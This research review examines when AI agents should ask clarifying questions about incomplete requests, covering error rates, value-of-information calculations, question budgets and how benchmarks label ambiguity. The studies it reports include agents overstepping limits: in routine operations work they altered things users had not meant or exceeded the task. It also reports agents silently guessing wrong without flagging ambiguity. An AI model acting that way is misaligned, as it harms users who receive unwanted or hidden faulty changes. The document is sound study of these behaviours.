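# When AI agents ask too many or too few questions about incomplete requests

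## The two errors and why one number cannot capture them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web. People often leave something out when they give an agent a task, and the agent can then either stop and ask or guess and carry on. A needless question wastes the user's time, and a wrong guess produces work that the user has to throw away or, worse, accepts without noticing the fault. Anyone who wants to measure this choice, or to change how often an agent asks, has to track both errors.

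### The agent, the harness and the request

An AI agent combines a model with a harness, the software that supplies the model's context and tools and runs its actions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for agents that write software. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to another program, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn is over. The model can also ask the user a question during this cycle. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five models and four harnesses on the same tasks and found that the rate of questions varied more between harnesses than between models. A measured rate of questions therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats a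 test of an agent as a test of the harness and model together.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how developers write to coding agents with the request "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Suppose the server takes orders for a web shop. The agent can easily find the crash by sending an empty order and reading the error, but it is harder to determine what the server should do instead of crashing. The server could reject the empty order with an error message, or it could accept the order and return an empty receipt, perhaps because another program sends empty orders on purpose to check that the server is running. Either change would stop the crash, but the user wants only one of them.

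This request is incomplete, meaning that information needed for the result the user wants is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Each such piece of information is a gap. Many papers call incomplete requests "underspecified". The server request needs only one more sentence to be complete, telling the agent to reject empty orders with the error message that other invalid orders receive. Short requests are not always incomplete. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts a request as incomplete when the missing information would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution.

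### Four outcomes and two rates

An agent that receives either version of the server request will ask a question or stay silent and start work, which makes four outcomes.

| | Complete request (includes the rule for empty orders) | Incomplete request (lacks the rule for empty orders) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent asks** | False ask: the user repeats what the request already contained | Correct ask: the user supplies the rule |
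| **Agent stays silent** | Correct silence: the agent applies the rule | Missed ask: the agent picks a rule, perhaps the wrong one |

An agent over-asks when it asks the user something whose answer was already available or would not have improved the result enough to justify the interruption. It under-asks when it proceeds on a guess even though the answer would have improved the result enough to justify asking. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information. A test estimates the two errors with separate rates. The false-ask rate (a false positive rate) is the share of complete tasks on which the agent asks, and the missed-ask rate (a false negative rate) is the share of incomplete tasks on which it does not.

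The rates only approximate the errors. If the agent responds to the incomplete server request by asking which programming language the server uses, it has over-asked, because the answer was in the files, but the test counts the question as a correct ask. If an agent fills in a missing detail too minor to matter without asking, it has not under-asked, but the test may still count a missed ask. Both rates also depend on the ambiguity label, which is the test designer's judgment of whether a task calls for a question.

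A test needs both rates. To see why, suppose it contains 50 complete and 50 incomplete tasks, and accuracy is the share of all 100 on which the agent correctly chose whether to ask a question.

| Invented agent | Asks on complete tasks | Asks on incomplete tasks | False-ask rate | Missed-ask rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Never asks | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
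| Eager | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| Reluctant | 5 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 10% | 40% | 75% |

An agent that always asks has a missed-ask rate of zero, and one that never asks has a false-ask rate of zero, so either could look flawless to a team that checked only one rate. If half the requests need a question, both agents are 50 percent accurate, which is no better than a coin toss. But accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between them, even though one agent's users would complain about too many questions and the other's about too few.

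Accuracy also moves with the mix of tasks. If *p* is the share of incomplete tasks, *F* the false-ask rate and *M* the missed-ask rate, then

accuracy = 1 − (1 − *p*) × *F* − *p* × *M*.

On a test with 80 complete and 20 incomplete tasks, the reluctant agent scores 84 percent and the eager one 66. If those proportions are reversed, the scores swap, although neither agent has changed its behavior. The two rates do not depend on the mix of tasks. If they add up to 100 percent, the agent asks equally often whether or not anything is missing, so its decision to ask carries no information about whether the task is complete.

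Real models come close to all four of these agents. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a full software issue or a shortened version of it, and recorded whether the agent asked anything in its first three turns. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and its accuracy was 50 percent. Llama 3.1 70B, when instructed to check carefully that it had all the necessary information, had a false-ask rate of 95 percent, a missed-ask rate of 9 percent and an accuracy of 47 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.5 under strong encouragement to ask and Claude Sonnet 4 under a neutral prompt had almost the same accuracy, at 76 and 74 percent. Sonnet 3.5 had a false-ask rate of 36 percent and a missed-ask rate of 10 percent, while Sonnet 4's rates were 8 and 44 percent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

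### Gaps that need the user and gaps that do not

An agent that notices a gap can often look for the answer before it chooses between asking and guessing. The server request does not name the faulty file, but the agent can find it using the error message. Vijayvargiya and colleagues distinguish such navigational details, which concern where to make the change, from informational details such as the expected behavior. Their simulated user, a language model playing the person who wrote the issue, would give file locations when asked. The agent could have found those locations in the code, so asking for them is over-asking even if the request has a real gap elsewhere.

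Some gaps about expected behavior do not need the user either. If every other part of the order server rejects invalid input with the same error message, that convention is good evidence for how to treat an empty order. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of a widely used set of coding tasks called SWE-Bench Pro, similarly distinguishes reasonable ambiguity, which nearby code and project conventions can often resolve, from true underspecification. The user needs to fill the gap when the answer exists only in somebody's head, for instance that a partner company's monitoring program sends those empty orders. The same seven-word request can therefore be complete in one project and incomplete in another.

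Kim and colleagues tested which details help an agent fix bugs by splitting bug reports into parts and varying which parts the agent received. Including the desired behavior raised the share of bugs fixed by up to 8 percentage points. Steps for reproducing the bug and details of the software environment made the request longer without measurable benefit. Perhaps this is because an agent can reproduce a crash itself but can't work out from the crash what the user wants instead.

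Gaps also differ in form:

- Information is *missing* when a needed value appears nowhere, as when a database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" and sets no time limit for "quick". The server request is of this form.
- It is *ambiguous* when the words allow several readings that lead to different results. "Handle empty orders properly" would be an example, and so is a request for "countries in the Middle East", since people draw that region differently.
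- It is *contradictory* when two instructions cannot both hold. The user might ask for an error message while the server's own documentation promises an empty receipt.

The database examples come from *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Of its planted gaps, 42 percent involve missing information, 36 percent ambiguous information and 22 percent contradictory information. This mix reflects the test's design and may not match what users leave out.

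It is not clear whether vague or missing information does more harm. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long tasks. They found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" can be especially hard on agents, because they often make a confident wrong assumption, whereas they may notice when a detail is deleted outright. Huang and colleagues, working from 48 other tasks, found that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. The answer probably depends on the tasks and on how the designers worded the vague versions.

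### Why ordinary benchmarks reward silent guessing

Most benchmarks for agents never give the agent a reason to ask questions. The history of SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from real issues on the code-sharing site GitHub, shows how this happened. The agent receives an issue's text and the project's code, and hidden tests check its fix. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks, with three reviewing each task, and flagged 38.3 percent as underspecified. In one task, the issue reported that a function in the scikit-learn library ignored a setting called "copy", but the hidden test required a deprecation warning with specific wording, which the project's developers had settled in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI removed tasks with such defects, which it considered unfair, and kept 500.

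Removing underspecified tasks from a benchmark is sensible for measuring coding skill, and it remains standard advice. Anthropic recommends that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in 2026, it estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, some of them because the prompt omitted requirements that the hidden tests enforced, and it withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. But removing such tasks also removes the ones on which an agent should have asked a question, so an agent that never asks is not penalized for it on the tasks that remain.

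Developers usually give coding agents less detail than benchmark tasks do. Kim and colleagues examined 718 opening requests from real sessions and found that 88 percent contained only a statement of the problem, alone or with a little extra context, compared with 7 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. When they cut benchmark tasks down to match, the share that seven models solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. This fairly modest loss suggests that agents can fill many of the gaps without help, but an average over tasks does not show how many of the successes came from lucky guesses.

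Scoring only the final result hides those guesses. Suppose the hidden test for the order server passes only if the server rejects empty orders. An agent that picks at random between rejecting them and returning an empty receipt will pass half the time, and each pass counts as much as one from an agent that checked with the user. Elfeki and colleagues make this objection to current benchmarks in general. If a benchmark has nobody to answer questions, asking scores worse than guessing, because an agent that stops to wait for a reply hasn't finished the task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own completion score and count clarification requests separately.

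*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) documents this kind of guessing. It took 51 data-science tasks, each requiring a model that predicts one column of a table, and gave that column a neutral name such as "val_1". It then added a decoy column, "val_2", with similar statistical properties, and changed the instruction to "predict value". Five agents chose the wrong column on 39 to 63 percent of the tasks, about what chance would give with two candidates, and none flagged the ambiguity. They had not been invited to ask questions, but they could have pointed out the problem. The original scoring program accepted the submissions as valid.

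A completion score can miss worse faults than a badly chosen column. Ji and colleagues tested agents on routine operations work, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release, with instructions of varying clarity and confirmation prompts switched off. In 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed something the user had not meant it to change or did more than the task required. A crude score could count deleting the wrong branch as completing the task. Huang and colleagues found the same gap between completing a task and doing what the user wanted when they left the task's constraints vague or unstated. Completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points compared with full instructions, while the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

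Research on clarifying questions began in search and question answering, where a question is only a small burden on the user. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, studied what a search system should ask someone who types only "dinosaur". Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *ConvAI3*, set up a contest in which systems rated each request's need for clarification from 1 to 4. In 2025 and 2026, much of the work moved to agents that run for dozens or hundreds of steps. Pu and colleagues point out that each question from such an agent interrupts the user's other work and delays the task until they reply, and that too many questions reduce the user's confidence in the agent.

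## Working out when a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent fixing the order server believes, with probability 0.7, that the user wants the server to reject empty orders. If the agent acts on that guess and is wrong, the user loses 60 minutes to finding the fault and having the work redone. Answering a question would take the user 5 minutes, including the time to get back to other work. The expected loss from acting now is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the probability were 0.95, the expected loss would be only 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, and the agent should go ahead.

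### The rule for a single question

Let *e* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is wrong and *c* the cost of asking. Acting at once loses *e* × *L* on average. Asking loses *c*, provided the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

*e* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *e* > *c* / *L*.

The ratio *c* / *L* is the break-even error probability. Here it is 5/60, or about 8 percent, so the agent should act on its guess only if it is at least 92 percent sure. The loss should include irreversible damage, such as a deleted branch, and the cost of asking should include the delay if the user is asleep or in a meeting.

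Suppose users give a useful answer only with probability *u*. The rest of the time, the agent has used the 5 minutes and still has to guess. Asking is then worthwhile only when *u* × *e* × *L* > *c*, which raises the break-even probability to *c* / (*u* × *L*). If half of all replies amount to "whatever you think is best", the break-even probability doubles to about 17 percent. An agent that is 85 percent sure should then act without asking, although it should ask a user who always gives useful answers.

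*CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns agents that remember users' preferences, models a question as having a fixed cost and some chance of getting a wrong answer. If the agent has two options and follows the answer, it still incurs the loss *L* whenever the answer is wrong, so the chance of a wrong answer adds directly to the break-even. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, the break-even rises from about 8 to about 13 percent.

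### What perfect information would be worth

The same reasoning extends to any number of interpretations and possible answers. Let *V* be the expected result of the best action on present information, and *V*(*y*) the expected result of the best action after hearing answer *y*. The value of information of a question is

VoI = Σ *P*(*y*) × *V*(*y*) − *V*,

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The agent should ask if this exceeds the question's cost.

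The expected value of perfect information is what the agent would gain from learning exactly what the user wants. In the example it is 18 minutes, because full knowledge would remove the whole expected loss. No question about the request can be worth more than that. If perfect information is expected to save less time than the quickest question would take, the agent can start work without calculating the value of each question.

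Most questions are worth less than this maximum. Suppose the remaining 0.3 of probability is split between returning an empty receipt (0.2) and silently discarding the order (0.1).

| Question to the user | Expected loss after the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| What should the server do with empty orders? | 0 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Should it reject them? | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
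| Should it discard them silently? | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |

If the user says yes to the second question, the agent knows what to do. If the user says no, the agent will choose the empty receipt and be wrong a third of the time, which leaves an expected loss of 0.3 × 1/3 × 60 = 6 minutes. The third question barely saves more than the 5 minutes it takes, because the user will usually say no and the agent will then do what it would have done anyway.

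This way of valuing information comes from the statistics and decision theory of the 1950s and 1960s. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to Lindley and Howard, and notes that in 2018 Rao and Daumé used the expected value of perfect information to rank clarifying questions.

An answer that would not change what the agent does is worth nothing, even if it concerns something important. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give the example of planning a candy blend from outdated ingredient prices. With the old price of glucose syrup, the best blend appears to earn $3,250 but will earn $2,800. The best blend is the same at either price, so asking about glucose syrup can't improve the plan. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

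The value of a question also depends on what else the agent knows. In another of the paper's tasks, which involves planning rides for two vehicles, learning that each ride has a 25-minute limit doesn't change the best plan by itself, but it does once the agent knows the other missing facts. An agent that values its questions one at a time can miss a question whose answer matters only in combination with others.

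### Where a language model gets the numbers

The arithmetic is easy given the probabilities, the loss and the cost. The simplest source for the probability is the model's stated confidence, such as a number from 1 to 100 given with its best guess. A more elaborate method has the model list several interpretations of the request and assign each a probability. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a list to value questions. The model predicts how a user with each interpretation would answer a candidate question, then re-estimates the probabilities given each answer. The loss and the cost usually come from the system's designer, though a user can also state them or hint at them by mentioning a deadline.

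Many agents use only the first of these numbers and ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. This ignores the stakes. With a question that costs 5 minutes, the confidence an agent needs before acting varies a great deal with the damage a mistake would do:

| Loss from a wrong guess | Break-even error probability | Confidence needed to act |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 50% |
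| 60 minutes | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| 600 minutes | 0.8% | 99.2% |

A 90 percent threshold is about right for the middle row, but it makes the agent pester users about trivial details in the first row and guess recklessly in the last.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a single hand-picked pair of conversations from two games in which an agent loses 0.05 points for each yes-or-no question it asks. Naming the right animal earns 1 point, and naming the right disease earns 10. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped at the 8th question, when it was only 55 percent sure, while an agent with a 90 percent confidence threshold continued to the 17th. Both gave the same correct answer. In the disease game, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions and gave a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent continued to the 13th and changed its mind.

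### How the calculation performed in four domains

Dong and colleagues tested their method on these two games, with 100 possible animals and 15 possible diseases, and on two less artificial tasks. In flight booking, the agent saw which flights a traveler had picked in five earlier rounds and had to choose among three new ones. In online shopping, the researchers removed details such as size and color from the requests the agent received. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. They tuned the fixed number and the threshold so that these alternatives would perform as well as possible.

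With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information method scored 14.14 on the animal and diagnosis games combined, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. The combined score covers ten animal games and one diagnosis, and its maximum is 20. Asking 20 questions about every animal and 10 about every patient scored slightly higher, at 14.40, because the penalty was so small. When the penalty rose to 0.05, that policy dropped to 6.00 and the value-of-information method scored highest, at 9.07. The method had a smaller advantage elsewhere, and in online shopping at the higher penalty it scored 0.52, slightly below the 0.54 for never asking.

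A wider range of prices, tested on the two games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives a less flattering picture:

| Price per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues emphasize the gain of 1.36, though the gain for the same model, games and price is only 0.26 in another of their tables. The value-of-information agent's loss in the bottom row is more revealing because it suggests that the agent overrated its questions. The best alternative there was never to ask, which the agent could also have done. With accurate estimates, it would, on average, do at least as well as an agent that never asks.

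These tasks are also easier for the method than most real work. The agent knew every possible animal and disease in advance, whereas a coding agent has no list of everything the user might have meant. The questions had few possible answers, and the designers had already set the reward. Even so, the model's probabilities were noticeably less reliable for diseases than for animals.

### Pricing the words a user reads and writes

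If every question has the same cost, asking for a one-word confirmation counts the same as asking for three paragraphs. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called REVOIR that bases the cost on word count instead. The user sets how many words they are willing to read and to write per message. Messages within those limits have no cost. Beyond them, the cost rises steadily until it reaches 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the limit. With limits of 100 words for reading and 50 for writing, a 120-word question that needs a 60-word reply costs 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. REVOIR would ask it only if it estimated that the reply would improve its final answer by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because short questions have no cost, this method does little to discourage asking many of them. The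 researchers separately capped questions at ten per conversation.

REVOIR also accounts for the user correcting the agent after it acts. If the user of the order server could spot a wrong guess immediately and fix it in 10 minutes, an agent that is 70 percent sure would lose only 3 minutes on average by acting, so a 5-minute question would no longer be worth asking. In a test on ambiguous factual questions with a small Llama model and generous word limits, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when users could not correct its answer. When they could, it asked 2.6 and received 1.3 corrections. Under the tightest limits, its questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0 when corrections were allowed, but questions and corrections together came to 2.2.

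Corrections from real people may help less than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person who holds the missing facts, and 43 percent of their replies to a wrong plan rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would fix it. An agent that expects a clear correction will then act too readily.

REVOIR's largest gains came on ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The researchers applied a tiny flat penalty per question, so the result doesn't test a per-word penalty. Given the profiles of other users as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of preferences with about two questions per task. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 43 percent with almost ten, and one that always asked satisfied 51 percent with 22. The examples account for part of REVOIR's lead, but without them it still satisfied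 about 50 percent, roughly matching the model that always asked with a tenth of the questions.

### A simple cap on questions

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compared a value-of-information method with a much cruder one, an "interruption budget" that limits how many questions the agent may ask per task. Eight models served simulated customers in retail, air travel, telecoms and online shopping, and the customers gave details only when asked. The budget counted only optional questions, not identity checks and confirmations that company policy required. Once an agent had used up its budget, the harness blocked further questions and instructed it to proceed with the information it had.

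To measure question burden, the researchers charged one unit for each message that asked something, up to one more if it was hard to read, and up to one more if it was avoidable. Another language model made these two judgments. Compared with unlimited asking, the budgets had these effects:

| Questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Task reward lost, in points out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
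|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their total reward, but an agent that never asks already earns much of that reward. The last column excludes the reward earned without asking. Still, the questions that a budget of three removed had added only 1.8 points per unit of burden, about half the average for unlimited asking. A user who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of burden is better off with the budget.

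The value-of-information method acted as a gate on agents' questions. Before an agent asked a question, the model listed up to five interpretations, proposed up to four questions and predicted the replies. The gate then approved the agent's question, replaced it with a higher-scoring one or rejected it. Agents with the gate asked slightly more questions per session than agents without it (2.91 against 2.84) and earned fewer points (47.4 against 49.4). Among approved questions, the rank correlation between the gate's estimate of their value and the judge's rating was 0.00, so questions with higher estimates were no more likely to be useful.

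This first comparison put the gate at a disadvantage, because after two revisions a draft went through even if the gate still rejected it. In a follow-up with three GPT models, Zhang and colleagues made the gate's verdicts binding and combined it with the same budgets of one to three questions. The agents asked almost as often with the gate as without it, so only the choice of questions differed. With the gate, they earned 4.6 points less at equal burden, and the judge rated their questions 8.8 points lower out of 100.

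### Whether the rule failed or the estimates did

The gate only approximated the rule. It measured how much a question would raise the probability of the likeliest interpretation and compared the rise with a fixed threshold of 0.27. When all wrong guesses are equally bad, this is the right quantity to measure, because multiplying it by the loss from a wrong guess gives the value of the question. In the order server example, the probability rises from 0.7 to 1, and 0.3 × 60 gives the same 18 minutes as before. But the gate could not account for some mistakes being worse than others, as booking the wrong flight is worse than booking the wrong seat, or for two interpretations sometimes calling for the same action. Its threshold was also arbitrary. In the order server example, it would reject a 5-minute question expected to save 15 minutes.

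The correlation of zero also calls for some caution, because it covers only approved questions, and leaving out the lowest estimates tends to weaken a correlation. The judge's ratings are also one model's opinion, not a measure of what each answer contributed. But neither point explains away the lost reward, which Zhang and colleagues measured with the tasks' own scoring. The gate's estimates were bad enough to lower the reward. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own version of the method, which seems right.

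The rule for a single question follows from arithmetic, so no experiment of this kind could refute it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include a proof that, if the agent's probabilities are correct, learning an answer never lowers the expected reward of its best available action, so only the cost of the question counts against asking. An experiment can, however, test whether a model supplies good enough estimates. REVOIR's own results suggest that its performance depends heavily on them. When the model assigned probabilities to complete sets of cooking preferences and had no example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 33 to 36 percent of the preferences, no better than an ordinary prompted agent. With the same model and decision rule, estimating each preference separately raised the figure to 49 to 52 percent.

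A cleaner test would calculate the value of each question independently of the model. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) does this in a supplier-selection task with known costs, by measuring how far each decision's expected cost exceeds the lowest the agent could have achieved. Tang and colleagues use 43 planning tasks, such as routing and staff scheduling, in which a solver calculates how much each missing fact matters. They pair facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that do not. For instance, one vehicle's early return time might force a new route, while another's makes no difference.

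The agents in this test chose their questions without calculating the value of information, and they were poor at identifying the useful ones. The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the look-alikes that did not. On most of the larger problems, this slight preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four models tested, asked about 11 questions per task on those problems and learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered. The missing information was valuable, since 5 to 28 percent of the models' first plans were unworkable when they had every fact in advance, compared with 58 to 98 percent when they had to ask.

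This helps explain why a crude budget can beat a more sophisticated calculation. Choosing a budget doesn't require an estimate for each question. A developer can measure how much reward each extra question adds on average and set the budget where that gain no longer outweighs the burden. This applies the same rule to averages over many tasks. The best budget differs between models. When Zhang and colleagues treated a unit of burden as equal to three points of reward, the three models that gained most from their questions did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

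Simple checks on individual questions can also help. In the same study, a reviewing step blocked questions whose answers the user had already given or the agent could look up. This cut burden by a further 13 percent and lowered reward by less than one point. In online shopping, however, the step sometimes treated the sizes listed on a product page as the size the customer wanted, and blocked questions the agent should have asked.

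Budgets do not suit every kind of work. On research tasks where the user held between 2 and 20 clues, budgets of one to eight questions reduced burden by only 16 percent and lowered reward by 3.1 points, which made them no better than unlimited asking at the same valuation. A cap on messages also encourages agents to put more questions in each one. With one message allowed, 64 percent of messages contained several questions, compared with 53 percent with no limit.

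## Deciding which test tasks really call for a question

A task calls for a question if asking at least one would do more good than harm. Test designers seldom know how much a wrong guess or an interruption would harm a real user, so they assign ambiguity labels by more practical methods, which can give the same task different labels. In the server request example, suppose a designer deleted the sentence telling the agent to reject empty orders, but every other part of the server rejects invalid input with the same error message.

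| Method | What the designer does | Label for the server request |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Asks people whether the text leaves out something essential | Incomplete: the text has no rule for empty orders |
| Removal | Deletes a detail from a complete request | Incomplete: the rule is gone |
| Agent trials | Checks whether agents fail without the detail | Complete: agents follow the convention and pass every time |
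| Computation | Works out whether the missing fact changes the best result | Incomplete: rejecting an order and returning a receipt need different code |

An agent that reads the neighboring code and starts work has made the right choice under one method, but under the other three it should have asked a question.

### Asking people to judge the text

OpenAI used human judgment to build SWE-bench Verified. Developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labeled. Three developers then rated how underspecified each issue was on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI kept the most severe rating, so one rating of 2 or 3 disqualified the task.

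This rule inflates the share of tasks that count as incomplete. If each developer independently flagged 15 percent of tasks, at least one of the three would flag 1 − 0.85³ = 39 percent of them, close to the 38.3 percent that OpenAI reported. Two or more would flag only 6 percent. Real developers tend to object to the same tasks, so the actual gap between these two shares is probably smaller. The rule works well for selecting complete control tasks, which a test includes to reveal unnecessary questions, because three people have found nothing seriously wrong with them. But many of the tasks it counts as incomplete would have been flagged by only one developer, so it is a poor way to select incomplete tasks.

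High overall agreement can hide disagreement about the difficult cases. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), a paper on clarifying questions about search queries, two of the authors labeled 80 queries as clear or ambiguous. They disagreed on only four, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.875, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But all four were among the 20 queries in a "hard" category of clear queries, so they disagreed on a fifth of that category.

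*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checked its labels with volunteers who had not worked on the benchmark. The benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and its designers made 45 of them ambiguous on purpose. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, and the thread contains two emails from Alice with that subject. The volunteers judged whether requests needed clarification and reached a clear majority on 61:

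| SABench's label | Majority: clarification needed | Majority: not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 10 | 3 |
| Unambiguous | 8 | 40 |

The majority agreed with 77 percent of the ambiguous labels and 83 percent of the unambiguous ones. The first figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 13 tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 92 percent. Kappa for this table is about 0.53, well below the figure for the search queries. People wanted clarification on 18 tasks, but for the eight in the lower left, SABench's label would count a question as an error. Those eight are the most troublesome for anyone measuring over-asking.

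The benchmark's designers concede that some of their labels are contestable. For instance, a sensible assistant might forward the later of Alice's two emails without asking. In a related audit, three volunteers judged whether the user had authorized particular actions, such as commenting on a linked ticket. They reached no clear majority on 28 of 106 actions.

### Removing a detail

When test designers delete information from a complete request, they know exactly what is missing, and a simulated user can supply it from the original. Vijayvargiya and colleagues assumed that the issues in SWE-bench Verified needed no further information and had GPT-4o summarize each one too abstractly for a coding agent to solve it. They did not use naturally underspecified issues because those have no verified complete version.

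The resulting gaps are unusually large. On average, the summaries kept less than 9 percent of the named entities in the originals. Naturally underspecified issues are more conversational and more often include code, error messages and steps to reproduce the problem. An agent that notices the gaps in these summaries may still overlook a single missing rule in an otherwise detailed issue.

Labeling by removal also assumes that the agent can't recover the missing detail. In one run, Qwen 3 Coder received a summary of an issue about two-digit years, which this method labels as needing a question. The agent instead used its knowledge of internet standards to decide that the existing cutoff year was wrong, and its fix was correct.

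### Running agents without the detail

Pu and colleagues label a shortened task by what happens when agents attempt it. They applied their LHAW procedure to three benchmarks, including TheAgentCompany, which simulates work at a software company:

1. **Choose base tasks.** Agents rarely finished these long tasks, so the researchers kept 13 of 33 on which three reference models passed at least half the checkpoints on average. A checkpoint tests one part of the work.
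2. **Divide the request into segments.** A language model scores each segment's criticality (how much harm a wrong value would do) and guessability (how easily an agent could recover the value) as 0, 0.5 or 1. A segment's priority is criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of a required output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of an essential input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.
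3. **Remove segments.** Deleting one or two segments at a time produced 233 candidate tasks. In a payroll task, the deleted words told the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings.
4. **Run repeated trials.** Agents attempt each candidate several times. The researchers record each attempt's terminal state, meaning the list of checkpoint results at the end. Two attempts that pass the first checkpoint and fail the second have the same terminal state.
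5. **Classify the candidate.** The class depends on how many attempts fully succeeded and whether their terminal states differed.

| Class | What happened in the trials | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | No attempt succeeded | 146 (63%) |
| Divergent | At least one attempt succeeded, and terminal states differed | 54 (23%) |
| Benign | Every attempt succeeded | 15 (6%) |
| New task | Every attempt failed the original checkpoints in the same way but completed the shortened task | 18 (8%) |

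The last class is for deletions that turn one complete request into another. If "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", every agent will return the full list and fail the original checkpoints, although nothing is missing from the new request. A candidate counts as a new task if a language model judges that all the attempts reached the same answer and that this answer completes the task as now written. Otherwise, it remains outcome-critical. Pu and colleagues discarded the new tasks and kept 85 of the others: 40 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and all 15 benign.

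A test of when agents ask questions can count outcome-critical tasks as incomplete and benign ones as complete, even though both have had information deleted. Whether a divergent task calls for a question depends on how often agents guess wrong and how much harm a wrong guess does. These classifications affect the reported error rates. In one set of runs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 74 percent of attempts at outcome-critical tasks, 73 percent at divergent ones and 58 percent at benign ones. All those questions are correct if every task with a deletion counts as incomplete, but if benign tasks count as complete, the agent has a false-ask rate of 58 percent.

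An agent's failure on a task with a missing detail is weak evidence that the detail was needed unless the agent succeeds when given it. Only nine of the 13 base tasks were fully solved by at least one reference model when no details were missing, so some of the 146 outcome-critical candidates may have been too hard. Even when agents could ask a simulated user, they solved only 15 to 20 percent of the outcome-critical tasks from TheAgentCompany. The outcome-critical label is more convincing for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, because Pu and colleagues started with tasks that all three reference models could solve. Success on its outcome-critical tasks fell from 88–100 percent to 8–14 percent when details were missing, and recovered to 52–76 percent when agents could ask.

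The number of trials matters too. An agent that guesses correctly a fifth of the time will fail all of three attempts with probability 0.8³, or 51 percent, and the task will then look outcome-critical. With ten attempts, the probability falls to 11 percent.

### Why these labels expire

When a task is labeled according to trials, the label depends on which models attempted it. LHAW includes 31 outcome-critical tasks derived from SWE-Bench Pro. Without the missing details, GPT-5.2 solved none of them, Gemini 3 Pro 26 percent, Gemini 3 Flash 39 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45 percent. GPT-5.2 also solved every divergent and benign task from that benchmark, as we would expect if its own trials had determined the labels. A test that counted all 31 tasks as incomplete would penalize Sonnet 4.5 for not asking questions about tasks it often solved without the missing details.

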